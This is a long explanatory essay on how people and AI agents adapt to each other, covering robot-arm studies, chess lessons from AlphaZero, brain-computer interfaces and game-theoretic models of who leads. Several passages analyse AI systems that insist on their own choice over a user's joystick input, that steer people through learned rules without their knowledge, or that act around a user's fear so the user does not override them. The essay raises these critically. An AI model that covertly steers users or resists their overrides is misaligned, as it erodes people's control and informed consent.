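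In that experiment, the expert had skills that many people already have. A harder question is whether an agent can teach something that no person knows. Go players encountered this possibility when AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished him and the commentators. But AlphaGo was designed to win, and people had to work out the idea behind the move themselves.

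In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that corresponded to plans of several moves. They kept those that carried information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then chose positions in which each idea mattered.

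One of these positions shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke an attack by an enemy pawn, then brought it back to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the enemy king. Players already knew this trick, but in one line of AlphaZero's analysis the weakness was serious enough to justify giving up the queen.

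Four grandmasters solved a set of chess positions on their own, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those positions, and then solved new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging in players who had so little left to learn from other people. But the percentages are based on few positions. The first three grandmasters saw 12 at each stage and the fourth saw 16, so the fourth's gain was one position. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The new positions may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice or luck.

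### When is the agent's way really better?

In the chess study, an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster found its move in a position before the lesson but chose differently in a related position afterwards, and the researchers counted this as a failure to learn. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so its choice is a sensible standard, but a different move is not always worse. Schut and colleagues picked chess partly because it is easier to check who is right in chess than in science or medicine. A program that taught doctors its own way of diagnosing would need a better test than whether they came to agree with it.

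The table-carrying study raises the same problem in a more ordinary setting. The robot's way was better because of where its sensors pointed, and the scoring did not include whether the person had to walk out backwards. The team might still be better off, since a robot that cannot see the door may hit the frame. But a designer who measures only the robot's part of the work could teach people to accept an inconvenience that a second camera would have removed. If people obey every command, they will also follow the robot when it is mistaken.

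Lessons from an agent differ in how useful they would be if the agent disappeared. A grandmaster can use a new idea against any opponent, and someone who has learned to reverse one car may be able to reverse another. Graffiti's A without a crossbar was of little use away from the devices that read it. It was still a reasonable thing to learn, because Graffiti takes about 15 minutes to learn, while typing, which Hawkins compared it with, takes weeks. Its value depended on how long Palm kept using it.

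In January 2003, less than seven years after Palm launched its own device, its software company announced that it would replace Graffiti with a system called Jot, under the name Graffiti 2. The company gave technical reasons, but BetaNews' *PalmSource Drops Graffiti for Jot* (2003) reports that it also admitted being influenced by a patent lawsuit from Xerox, the owner of Unistrokes. A marketing director said, "People don't want to learn a new alphabet". Neowin's *Writing on the Wall for Graffiti* pointed out that existing owners might have to learn one if they upgraded. Graffiti 2 required two strokes each for I, K, T and X.

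Such changes hurt slow learners most. Suppose again that a robot's arrangement of the kitchen saves ten seconds a meal, and that the manufacturer replaces it after 100 meals. A cook who lost five minutes learning it comes out nearly 12 minutes ahead. A cook who lost half an hour ends up about 13 minutes behind, and then has to learn the next arrangement. The average is close to zero, so a manufacturer that looked only at the average would miss both the gain and the loss.

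## Does mutual adaptation beat both one-sided designs?

In the fifty-round example, an agent that insisted for three rounds and then gave way to anyone who hadn't switched earned more on average than one that always followed or one that always insisted. But the example used invented people, and real people may be harder to read or may resent a robot that resists them.

### Three robots and two bottles

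Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, compared the three designs in an experiment with 51 people. Each person used a joystick to direct a robot arm clearing two bottles off a table. The person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. The insistent robot went to the better bottle whatever the person did. The following robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and went there. The selective robot estimated how willing the person was to switch, and insisted on the better bottle only if they seemed likely to do so.

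The selective robot's model of people depends on α, the probability that a person who disagrees with the robot switches to its choice. In the model, people have a bounded memory, which in this experiment means they react only to the robot's latest move. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and loses 0.32 points for each step on which it and the person are heading for different bottles. If we ignore the lower weight the robot gives to later points, it loses 0.96 points over three steps of disagreement and 1.28 over four. Holding out for a fourth step therefore brings the total loss above the one extra point for the better bottle.

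Only the robot moves the arm, so without the penalty, a robot that maximized its points would ignore the joystick. The penalty is small when the robot starts by moving straight ahead, because the person can't yet tell which bottle it is heading for. If both bottles seem equally likely, the penalty for that step is only 0.16.

The robot learns α from what the person does, choosing among five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it first treats them as equally likely, then clearly heads right while the person keeps pushing left. It then rules out a value of 1, and the probability that the person will never switch rises from 20% to 40%. After a second refusal, that probability rises to 53%, and the robot's average estimate of α has fallen from its initial 0.5 to 0.17.

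By the third attempt, 9 of the 16 people with the selective robot had changed to the better bottle, and 12 had gone to it at least once. Only one of those who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. With the following robot, 15 of 17 people kept to the worse bottle in every attempt. The insistent robot, which the other 18 people used, got the best score because it always went to the better bottle, but people trusted it least. Trust in the selective robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than for the insistent one. The following robot had the highest trust ratings, but they were not significantly higher than the selective robot's. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

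### What the result depends on

The differences in score are small because the goals were worth 11 and 10. On the third attempt, pairs averaged 10.56 points with the selective robot, 11 with the insistent robot, and at most 10.12 with the following robot. In a real kitchen the gap could be much larger, for instance if the arm is likely to drop one of the bottles.

The researchers also assumed that the robot knew which goal was better. Suppose instead that the robot is right in 80% of its disagreements with people, and that 9 people in 16 switch to its goal whether it is right or wrong. The insistent robot then reaches the better bottle 80% of the time, the selective robot 54% and the following robot 20%. If the robot is right in only 20% of disagreements, the following robot comes first at 80%, the selective robot is again second at 46%, and the insistent robot falls to 20%.

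Mutual adaptation could beat both one-sided designs if people insisted on their own choice mainly when they had a good reason. Someone who knows that the right-hand bottle is cracked will keep steering left, while someone who picked a bottle at random may switch. A robot that gives way to determined people would then benefit from what they know. The experiment could not test this, because the bottles stood symmetrically on the table and people had no reason to prefer either.

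The trust ratings also call for some caution. The researchers told people with the following and selective robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They describe no such warning for the insistent robot, whose users needed it most, so surprise may explain some of the distrust. In simulations, the selective robot also sometimes took stubborn people, those with an α of 0, to the better bottle instead of giving way. They had steered straight ahead at first, and by the time the robot recognized that they wouldn't switch, its arm was so close to the better bottle that it carried on.

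Mutual adaptation is more likely to outscore both one-sided designs when the person can stop the task. In the table-carrying task, a robot that always insists gets nothing done if its partner never switches. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that mutual adaptation also outperformed following the person in experiments on handling objects together and on moving around people, with similar trust. Those comparisons support trying to influence people, but they don't show that giving way to some of them scores better than always insisting.

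### Handing over the lead once

A robot can also start in the lead and hand over when the person loses patience. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) describes such a robot, which helps a person carry an object past obstacles. The routes differ in length and in the width of their gaps. The robot estimates how likely the person is to prefer each route, and adds to a running total of discomfort whenever the team heads somewhere the person probably doesn't want to go. The person's stubbornness is its starting value multiplied by exp(discomfort ÷ η), where η is higher for more tolerant people. When stubbornness exceeds 1, the person takes over and leads until the end.

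Suppose stubbornness starts at 0.5, and at every step there is a 60% chance that the person prefers another route. Discomfort then grows by 0.6 a step. A sensitive person (η = 5) takes over after 6 steps, and a tolerant one (η = 15) takes over after 18.

The researchers based these values of η on the answers of 20 people who watched videos of a robot leading the way and said when they would stop following it. In simulation, the method reduced a combined measure of distance and collision risk by about 1% to 3% for sensitive people and 6% to 22% for tolerant ones, compared with letting the person lead throughout.

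These figures show that the robot's guidance can help, but not that handing over the lead does. The measure of cost was the robot's own, and the results don't include a robot that led throughout. The reduction in cost was largest for tolerant people, whom the robot led for longest, so a robot that never handed over the lead might have scored at least as well.

A handover can also come too late to make much difference. In one simulated journey, the person preferred a different route from the robot's and eventually took the lead, but by then the team had gone so far along the robot's route that it had become the person's best option too. Mahmud and colleagues count this as successful influence. The team did take a more efficient route, but the robot had not persuaded the person that it was the better choice at the start. The simulation also leaves out how people feel about getting the lead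 so late, and none of the 20 participants carried anything with a robot.

### When both partners change at once

Handing over the lead only once also keeps the partners from repeatedly swapping choices. Without some such limit, two partners who are both willing to adapt can stay mismatched for a long time. Suppose the cook looks for the pan by the stove while the robot puts it in the cupboard. After each failed evening, each may switch to the place the other just used. They match the next evening only if exactly one of them switches.

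| Chance that the cook switches | Chance that the robot switches | Chance that they match the next evening | Average evenings until they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | they never match |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 1.1 |

Two partners who are both likely to switch do badly because they keep switching at the same time and remain mismatched. They can avoid this by changing at different speeds, by taking turns, or by having only one partner switch. If only one of them may switch each evening, even partners who each have a 90% chance of switching match after 1.1 evenings on average.

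Each remedy also affects whose way the pair adopts. When the cook has a 90% chance of switching and the robot 10%, the pan ends up in the robot's place 99% of the time. So a designer who makes the robot switch less often to keep the pair stable also makes the cook do nearly all the adapting.

Software agents can get stuck in the same way. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used several existing methods to train agents for the cooking game Overcooked. When their partners adapted to them, the agents kept switching between recipes without settling on one.

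Two agents that learn together can also adapt so closely to each other that they work poorly with other partners. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tests two cooks who choose among three salads without speaking and must each add one of the ingredients. Nine agents each trained alongside a partner that was learning at the same time. They always succeeded with their own training partners, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs. They often failed even when both partners made the same salad. The researchers conclude that the pairs had developed private signals that had nothing to do with cooking and that no other partner understood.

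### Training against partners that stay still

Biswas and colleagues prevent such signals by training in stages. They begin with simple programs that don't adapt, each with its own way of playing. Next they train partners to work with these programs, and the partners learn to wait, see which salad the other cook is making, and help with it. The researchers then freeze the partners, so that they can still respond to the other cook but can't learn anything new, and train the final agent, NestRL, to work with them. NestRL gains nothing by inventing a private signal, because its frozen partners can't learn to read it.

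NestRL learned to lead, choosing a salad before its partner in about 80% of games with new simulated partners, and the partner then usually made the same one. If a partner might be unable to make some of the salads, NestRL picked up an ingredient and waited for a reaction. Partners that could use the ingredient typically responded after 12 steps, and the others after 29. This difference gave NestRL some information about what its partner could make, but when its first choice was wrong, only about one game in eight ended in a finished salad. NestRL switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of these games, and 21% of the games with a switch succeeded, while none succeeded without one.

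The training method seems to matter more than the agent's design. PACE, an existing agent, succeeded with new adaptive partners 56% of the time after its original training and 83% of the time after nested training (compared with 82% for NestRL).

Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people recruited online. Each person played ten 40-second games with NestRL and ten with PACE. They delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Results with NestRL improved over each set of five games, while results with PACE stayed about the same. People felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive.

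This is good evidence that an agent works better with people if it has trained with partners that respond to it. It is weaker evidence on whether to choose leading, following or mutual adaptation, because PACE is also built to adapt. An agent that made the same salad every time would have been easy to follow and might have done well too. The agent also had nothing to teach, since people earned the same bonus whichever salad the pair made. The game tests only whether partners can agree, whereas the experiment with the bottles tested whether they could agree on the better option.

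Nested training also has a theoretical limit. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. They avoid this problem in their own method by assuming that people reason about the agent in a limited and orderly way, but acknowledge that people may adapt differently.

### Brain-computer interfaces

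Engineers can turn off a program's learning but not its user's. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, by Flathmann and McNeese, reports a 60-person experiment in which participants adapted to AI teammates even when those teammates changed. So when an agent is designed to adapt to a person, the person may still be adapting to it too.

A brain-computer interface lets someone control a device with brain signals, which a program called a decoder turns into commands. The person learns to produce clearer signals, and the decoder can learn to read them better. *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles* calls coordinating these two processes an unsolved problem, partly because the changes in the brain are poorly understood and hard to control.

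In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) mostly had the person and the decoder take turns adapting. They trained two men with tetraplegia for an international competition in which people use brain signals to race characters through a video game. The men gave commands by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. A race would take 54 seconds with perfect control, 162 with no commands, and 240 with constant wrong commands. The researchers recalibrated each man's decoder only twice over several months, so he had long periods to practise with an unchanging decoder.

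One man's average time fell from 139 to 117 seconds between the first and last sessions, and the other's fell from 146 to 118. In the competition, the first man set the record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round but lost control in the final and finished fourth. The second man won the gold medal.

The game's controls changed as well. After trying two other designs, the researchers added a third command that the system sent whenever the player did nothing for a set time. At the first man's suggestion, they let him trigger it by giving the other two commands in quick succession instead. His last ten races with the waiting rule averaged 130 seconds, and his first ten with the new rule averaged 112. Some of the gain therefore came from changing the task, which neither the person nor the decoder could have done alone.

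Perdikis and colleagues credit mutual learning for the team's success. Six of the ten competing teams answered a questionnaire, and their replies suggest that they focused on improving their decoders and did little to train their pilots. This supports the mutual-learning explanation, but the teams also differed in their pilots and equipment, and the study followed only two people, without a control group. Still, it gives good reason to think the person's learning matters. In *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*, Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti (2025) found more evidence of this in 15 healthy people who practised controlling an interface by imagining syllables. Their control improved overall within five days, though some people learned much more than others.

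A decoder cannot stay fixed indefinitely, because brain signals change. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* presents a decoder that retrains itself by inferring which target the person was trying to reach. This method outperformed another kind of automatic recalibration in a month-long test with one person who had an implanted interface. The person doesn't have to stop to recalibrate, but the decoder may change while they are still learning to use it.

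If the person and the decoder both make large corrections at once, they can overshoot. Suppose a cursor lands 10 centimetres too far to the right. The person aims 10 centimetres further left and the decoder also shifts the cursor 10 centimetres left, so it lands 10 centimetres too far to the left. If both correct the new error in full, the cursor lands 10 centimetres too far to the right again. If the person still corrects in full but the decoder corrects only a tenth of each error, the cursor is 1 centimetre off on the next attempt and 1 millimetre off on the one after that.

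Researchers have tried to predict such outcomes since at least 2013, when Merel, Fox and colleagues simulated the person and the decoder as two learners in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*. In the preprint *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri and colleagues tested a model based on game theory with 14 people. Participants followed a target on a screen, using muscle signals to control a cursor while a decoder adapted to them. In the version published in 2026, how fast the decoder learned affected both how well the person and decoder performed together and the researchers' estimates of how people were controlling the cursor.

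But those estimates can change even if the person doesn't. Waggoner (2026) points out in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that a new decoder moves the cursor differently and so puts the person in different situations. Similarly, a cook may reach left more often only because the robot now leaves more pans there. Waggoner also proves that a person's way of responding can change without changing the estimates. The experiment therefore supports conclusions about how the pair behaves, but not about exactly how the person adapts.

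Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to help separate the person's response from the situations the decoder creates. Keeping the decoder fixed can also help. In the Cybathlon study, the brain patterns for imagined hand and foot movements kept becoming more distinct after the last recalibration, when the decoder was no longer changing. That is hard to explain unless the men were still learning.

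## What does game theory say about who should lead?

In game theory, what a player gains by leading depends on whether the players want the same result. If they want different results, it also depends on how fast each adjusts to the other.

### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose a person chooses h and a machine chooses m. Each has a cost that depends on both choices, c<sub>H</sub>(h, m) for the person and c<sub>M</sub>(h, m) for the machine, and each tries to keep its own cost low. A player's best response is the choice that minimizes its own cost, given the other player's choice. The machine's best response to h, written BR(h), is the m that minimizes c<sub>M</sub>(h, m).

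In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. In symbols, a pair of choices (h<sub>N</sub>, m<sub>N</sub>) is a Nash equilibrium if c<sub>H</sub>(h<sub>N</sub>, m<sub>N</sub>) ≤ c<sub>H</sub>(h, m<sub>N</sub>) for every h, and c<sub>M</sub>(h<sub>N</sub>, m<sub>N</sub>) ≤ c<sub>M</sub>(h<sub>N</sub>, m) for every m.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice first and a follower then chooses the best response. If the person leads, they choose the h that minimizes c<sub>H</sub>(h, BR(h)), and the machine plays its best response, BR(h). The resulting pair of choices is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the person takes into account how the machine's choice will change with their own.

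### When both partners want the same thing

In the fifty-round example, a cook and a robot earn 8 a round if both store things by kind, 10 if both store them by use, and 0 if they don't match. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, since a partner who switches alone gets 0. The pair therefore can't choose between them just by looking for an equilibrium, but a leader can make the choice. If the robot visibly commits to storing by use, the cook can earn 10 by joining in or 0 by refusing. If the cook commits to it first, the robot faces the same choice. As long as both know the payoffs and the follower best-responds, the pair earns 10 whoever leads.

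The order of moves matters when the follower responds imperfectly, for instance because of a mistaken belief. Suppose the cook wrongly thinks that storing by use is worth only 6. If the cook leads, the cook will choose storing by kind, and the pair earns 8. If the robot leads with storing by use, the cook still joins in, because 6 is better than 0, and the pair earns 10. If the robot is the one with the mistaken belief, the cook should lead. This is a good argument for letting the better-informed partner lead, but somebody has to know which partner that is, and the argument fails if the cook never switches.

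### Leading someone who is still learning

People's mistaken beliefs can change as they watch a robot work. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this process. In each round, the robot acts first and the person chooses the best response given their current beliefs. The person then has a fixed probability of learning the true payoffs of the action the robot just took, but learns nothing about its other actions. The researchers call this partial adaptation, in contrast to earlier models in which a person who adapts adopts the robot's whole way of doing the task.

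They tested the model with 60 people, each of whom cleared a table with a robot three times. The person put cups in a blue bin while the robot dealt with two bottles. The robot had no information about where a green bin stood, so when it reached for a bottle it could push the green bin and knock the blue one off the table. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle while it was full of water. At the start, people didn't know about either limitation. The payoff was the number of objects that ended up in the bins.

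| What the robot does | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches for the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches for both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers assumed that people would learn from a failure with probability 0.9. A robot that reaches for both bottles every time then has an expected payoff of 0 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, or 7.56 in total. Reaching only for the nearer bottle gives 6.78, and doing nothing gives 6. The robot should therefore fail on purpose in the first round to show the person what it cannot do. With only two rounds, doing nothing has the highest expected payoff, because the person has too little time to use the lesson.

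The comparison robot assumed that any failure would teach people everything. It reached for the nearer bottle first, because that seemed the easier way to teach them, and then for both. But seeing the bin fall gives people no reason to think the other bottle is too heavy. In one version of the experiment, six of the ten people with this robot left the bottle full in the second round.

Teams with the partial-adaptation robot scored 42% more when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round and entered the answer. People learned somewhat more slowly than the researchers had assumed. When the robot had to infer their progress, 73% of people with the partial-adaptation robot gave the right response in the second round, and all of them did in the third.

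The experiment shows that a leader needs an accurate idea of what the follower has learned. Both robots led, so it isn't evidence that leading works better than following. A robot that could say "the full bottle is too heavy for me" might not have needed to fail.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that a robot that can tell what the person has learned should never rely for a while on a lesson the person already knows and then start teaching a better one. If the better lesson is worth teaching now, it was worth more earlier, when more rounds remained in which to use it. This makes the best plan quick to compute. A robot that can't tell what the person knows has to consider three states of knowledge for each of its actions, which makes 59,049 combinations for ten actions.

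### Leading someone who misjudges the risks

Some people may not correct their beliefs at all. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies the "helper-AI problem", in which an AI and a person share a goal but disagree about how the world works. The AI has the correct view and knows what the person gets wrong. It commits to a way of acting, and the person chooses the best response according to their mistaken view.

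In one of their simulations, the AI drives a car on a motorway. The person overestimates the risk of an accident and so prefers a slower lane than is best. They can override the AI, but doing so has a cost. Some invented numbers show why the AI should take the person's fear into account:

| Lane | True value | Value the person expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 5 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 |

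Suppose overriding the AI reduces the payoff by 2. If the AI takes the fast lane, the person expects 3 from leaving it alone and 6 − 2 = 4 from moving to the slow lane, so they override, and the actual payoff is also 4. If the AI takes the middle lane, the person expects 5 from leaving it alone and 4 from overriding, so they don't intervene, and the actual payoff is 8. A person driving alone would choose the slow lane and get 6.

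The simulations produced the same ranking when the penalty for overriding the AI was small. The AI that allowed for the person's error did best. The AI that assumed the person saw the world correctly did worse than one that acted on the person's mistaken view, because the person kept overriding it and incurring the penalty.

When the penalty for overriding was higher, the simulated people intervened less and the results came closer to the best possible. In the example, once the penalty rises above 3, the person leaves the car in the fast lane and the pair gets 10. This doesn't justify making the override awkward to use, because the result assumes that the AI is right. If the person has noticed ice that the AI has missed, an awkward override keeps the car in a dangerous lane. The simulations also involved no real people, and real drivers might lose some of their fear after a few safe journeys.

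### When the partners want different things

In the example of the dropped telephone call, the caller gets 1 and the person who waits gets 2. If one person can commit to waiting, the other gets 1 by calling and 0 by waiting, so the other calls and the leader, who committed, gets 2.

A leader can usually do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. It can make its equilibrium choice, and a follower with only one best response will then make its own equilibrium choice. If another choice brings a better result, the leader can make that one instead. But a player who does better by leading than in the Nash equilibrium might do better still by following. In rock-paper-scissors, where no fixed pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, whoever shows a hand first loses.

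Chasnov and colleagues designed their game so that these outcomes were far enough apart for an experiment to distinguish them. The person's choice h was a position on the screen between −1 and 1. The height of the bar showed the person's cost, which was

c<sub>H</sub>(h, m) = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125.

The machine's cost was

c<sub>M</sub>(h, m) = m²/2 − hm + h².

With h fixed, the machine's cost changes with m at the rate m − h. This is zero when m = h, so the machine does best by copying the person. With m fixed, the person's cost changes with h at the rate h − m/3 + 2/15, so their best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. In a Nash equilibrium both equations hold. Substituting m = h into the second gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h and m are both −0.2.

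If the person leads, they know that m will equal whatever h they choose. Their cost becomes 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person's cost falls from 0.144 in the Nash equilibrium to 0.080, while the machine's stays at 0.020.

The machine could also lead by fixing its position m first, knowing that the person will respond by choosing m/3 − 2/15. The machine's cost is lowest at m = −0.08, where the person chooses −0.16. Both the machine's cost and the person's are lower than in the Nash equilibrium, so a follower can benefit from being led.

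A leader can do better still by committing to a rule, as a shop does when it offers free delivery on orders over a certain amount and lets customers decide what to buy. Game theorists call the outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. If the machine's rule is m = Lh, where L is a number it chooses, the person's cost contains the linear term (2/15 − 22L/75)h. At L = 5/11 that term disappears, leaving a positive multiple of h² plus a constant. The person's cost is then lowest at h = 0, where m is also 0 and the machine's own cost is zero.

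The table also includes a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, an outcome in which each player has correctly predicted how the other reacts and has chosen the best reaction to that.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads by fixing its position | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
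| Each correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads by choosing a rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### What people did in these games

Chasnov and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and published the experiments in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Each of the three experiments had a different group of 20 people, who saw the bar but not the machine's choices.

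The first experiment varied the machine's speed. At the fastest setting the machine copied the person, and at the slowest it stayed at −0.2. People's positions shifted from about −0.2 with the slowest machine to about 0.2 with the fastest. At each extreme, their positions did not differ significantly from the prediction for that extreme, but did differ significantly from the prediction for the other. With only 20 people, the match between positions and predictions could still be somewhat inexact.

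People searched for the lowest bar in both cases, which didn't require them to reason about the machine. The machine's speed determined where they found it. When the machine stayed still, the lowest bar was at −0.2. When the machine copied every movement at once, the bar's height already included the machine's reaction, and the lowest bar was at 0.2.

The second experiment tested a machine that tried to predict the person. The machine started by copying them. In one trial of each pair, it added a small constant to its position and measured how far the person moved in response. It then adopted the best rule for someone who reacted that way. Theory predicts that after ten rounds, L will have risen from 1 to about 1.35 and the person and machine will have approached the fourth outcome in the table. Better prediction would then have more than doubled the machine's cost and helped the person.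 In the experiment, how people responded to the machine changed significantly, but the change in where they ended up was not significant.

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its own rule by changing L, without estimating what the person was trying to achieve. By the end, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, although L had not quite reached the predicted value.

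This machine's steering left people worse off only compared with where they started. By the theoretical figures, a person's cost is a fifth higher than when they lead a machine that copies them, but a third lower than in the Nash equilibrium. Comparing these costs doesn't settle the moral question of whether the machine wrongs people by steering them without their knowledge.

The results held when the researchers repeated all three experiments with cost functions of a different shape, and when they ran the third with nine different targets for the machine. They suggest that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its rule. For example, someone who knew that the machine was testing rules could accept a tall bar for a few trials to raise the machine's cost for the bad ones. The machine might then learn to anticipate this, and the two could keep adjusting to each other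 indefinitely, but the researchers saw no sign of such a contest.

Agreement can also leave both players better off than having the person lead. If the person in this game chose 0.1 and the machine 0.2, the person's cost would be 0.058 and the machine's 0.010, both lower than in the Nash equilibrium or when the person leads. But neither player would keep to that choice without some commitment, since each could lower its own cost by changing it. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) found a similar problem between people. In physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, pairs mostly ended up at Nash equilibria, while individuals who played both sides, using one hand for each, found the cooperative solution.

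### More information, worse results

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with four groups of 30 people, tested whether people lead better if they can see more. Three groups saw a circle whose size showed their current cost, much like the bar. As before, when the machine adapted faster, the outcome moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the one in which the person leads. People's costs fell, while the machine's stayed roughly constant.

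The fourth group saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed the cost at nearby positions. This extra information moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium.

The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the dots as if the machine would stay at its current position. If such a grid were added to the game of Chasnov and colleagues, with the person and a fast machine both at 0.2, the dots to the left would look better, because the person's best position against a machine fixed at 0.2 is about −0.07. When the person moved left, the machine would copy them, and the grid would again show a better position further left. This would continue until both reached −0.2, where the person's cost is much higher than at the start.

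The two groups were made up of different people and had different instructions, so the grid may not explain the whole difference between them. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with displays that show people their options. If an agent will react to what the person does, the display should include that reaction.

### Why the slower player can lead

Outside these games, computers often adjust much faster than people do. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what this means for systems that make decisions about people, such as a bank's program for judging loan applications. Applicants who know how the program works may change their behaviour to get a better score. Researchers had usually treated the bank as the leader, because it publishes a rule and applicants respond. Zrnic and colleagues argue that who leads depends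 on how quickly each side updates relative to the other.

Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer gains little by beating the current filter, because the company will soon replace it. The spammer does better to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted. A leader reasons this way, so the slower player leads and the faster one follows. In another example from the paper, ride-hailing drivers logged off together, waited for the pricing program to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged on again.

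Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides can be better off when the people lead. In a simple version of one of their examples, a lender predicts how reliable applicants are from a single measurement, which applicants can inflate by up to 2 units. If everyone inflates it by x, the lender's best response is to give the measurement a weight of 1/(1 + x²), and applicants gain x times that weight.

If the lender leads, it fixes the weight it gives the measurement before applicants respond, so they inflate the measurement by the full 2 units. The lender anticipates this and sets the weight at 0.2, so applicants gain 0.4. If applicants lead, they consider that the weight will fall as they inflate more. They stop at 1 unit, the lender sets the weight at 0.5, and applicants gain 0.5. The lender benefits too, because the measurement is more informative. Its loss from inaccurate predictions, above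 the unavoidable minimum, falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

These are mathematical results, which the researchers illustrated only with simulated applicants. They fit the first experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, in which people led the fastest machine without trying to. But moving slowly only gives a player the opportunity to lead. The unmoving machine in that experiment stayed at −0.2, so it got only the Nash outcome. To gain from leading, it would have had to anticipate the person's response and choose −0.08. An agent that adapts slowly only for stability may therefore leave both partners worse off than one that chooses its position carefully.

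### What these models leave out

All of these results depend on knowing what the players want. Chasnov and colleagues gave people a goal and displayed their cost as a bar, but a cook has no such display of how well the kitchen suits them. A cook who can't easily compare arrangements may search less thoroughly and settle on a different one. The two models with shared goals have a related weakness, because in both the leader already knows the truth about the task.

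The models also assume that people's preferences don't change, except when a person corrects a false belief. But people may come to like an arrangement because they are used to it, and then it is unclear which preferences should count. Preferences are hard to track even in a simple physical task. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports an experiment in which 20 people made wrist movements with and without help from a robot that continually estimated their priorities. For one typical participant, the estimates rose from their starting value and levelled off after about 20 seconds. It isn't clear from the rise alone whether the person's priorities had changed or the robot had measured them better. Coordination also improved over successive trials with the robot, so people's behaviour may still have been changing after the first estimates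 settled.

Finally, these models include only one person or treat a whole population as one person. The applicants in the lending example do best if they all stop at 1 unit. But a single applicant hardly affects the lender's weight, so each would gain by inflating the measurement a little more. The ride-hailing drivers could lead the pricing program only because they acted together. A household can have the same problem. If two cooks take turns and keep the frying pan in different places, a robot that quickly copies whoever cooked last will put the pan in the wrong place every evening.

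## Do people prefer a predictable partner to a higher-scoring one?

Game theory treats a player's payoff as a full account of what the player wants. Many researchers doubt that a team's score plays the same role for people who work with AI agents, and so doubt that people prefer whichever agent gives their team the best score. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites earlier work for the view that people prefer rule-based agents, which don't adapt, to agents that learn, because rule-based agents are predictable and easy to work with.

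### The evidence from Hanabi

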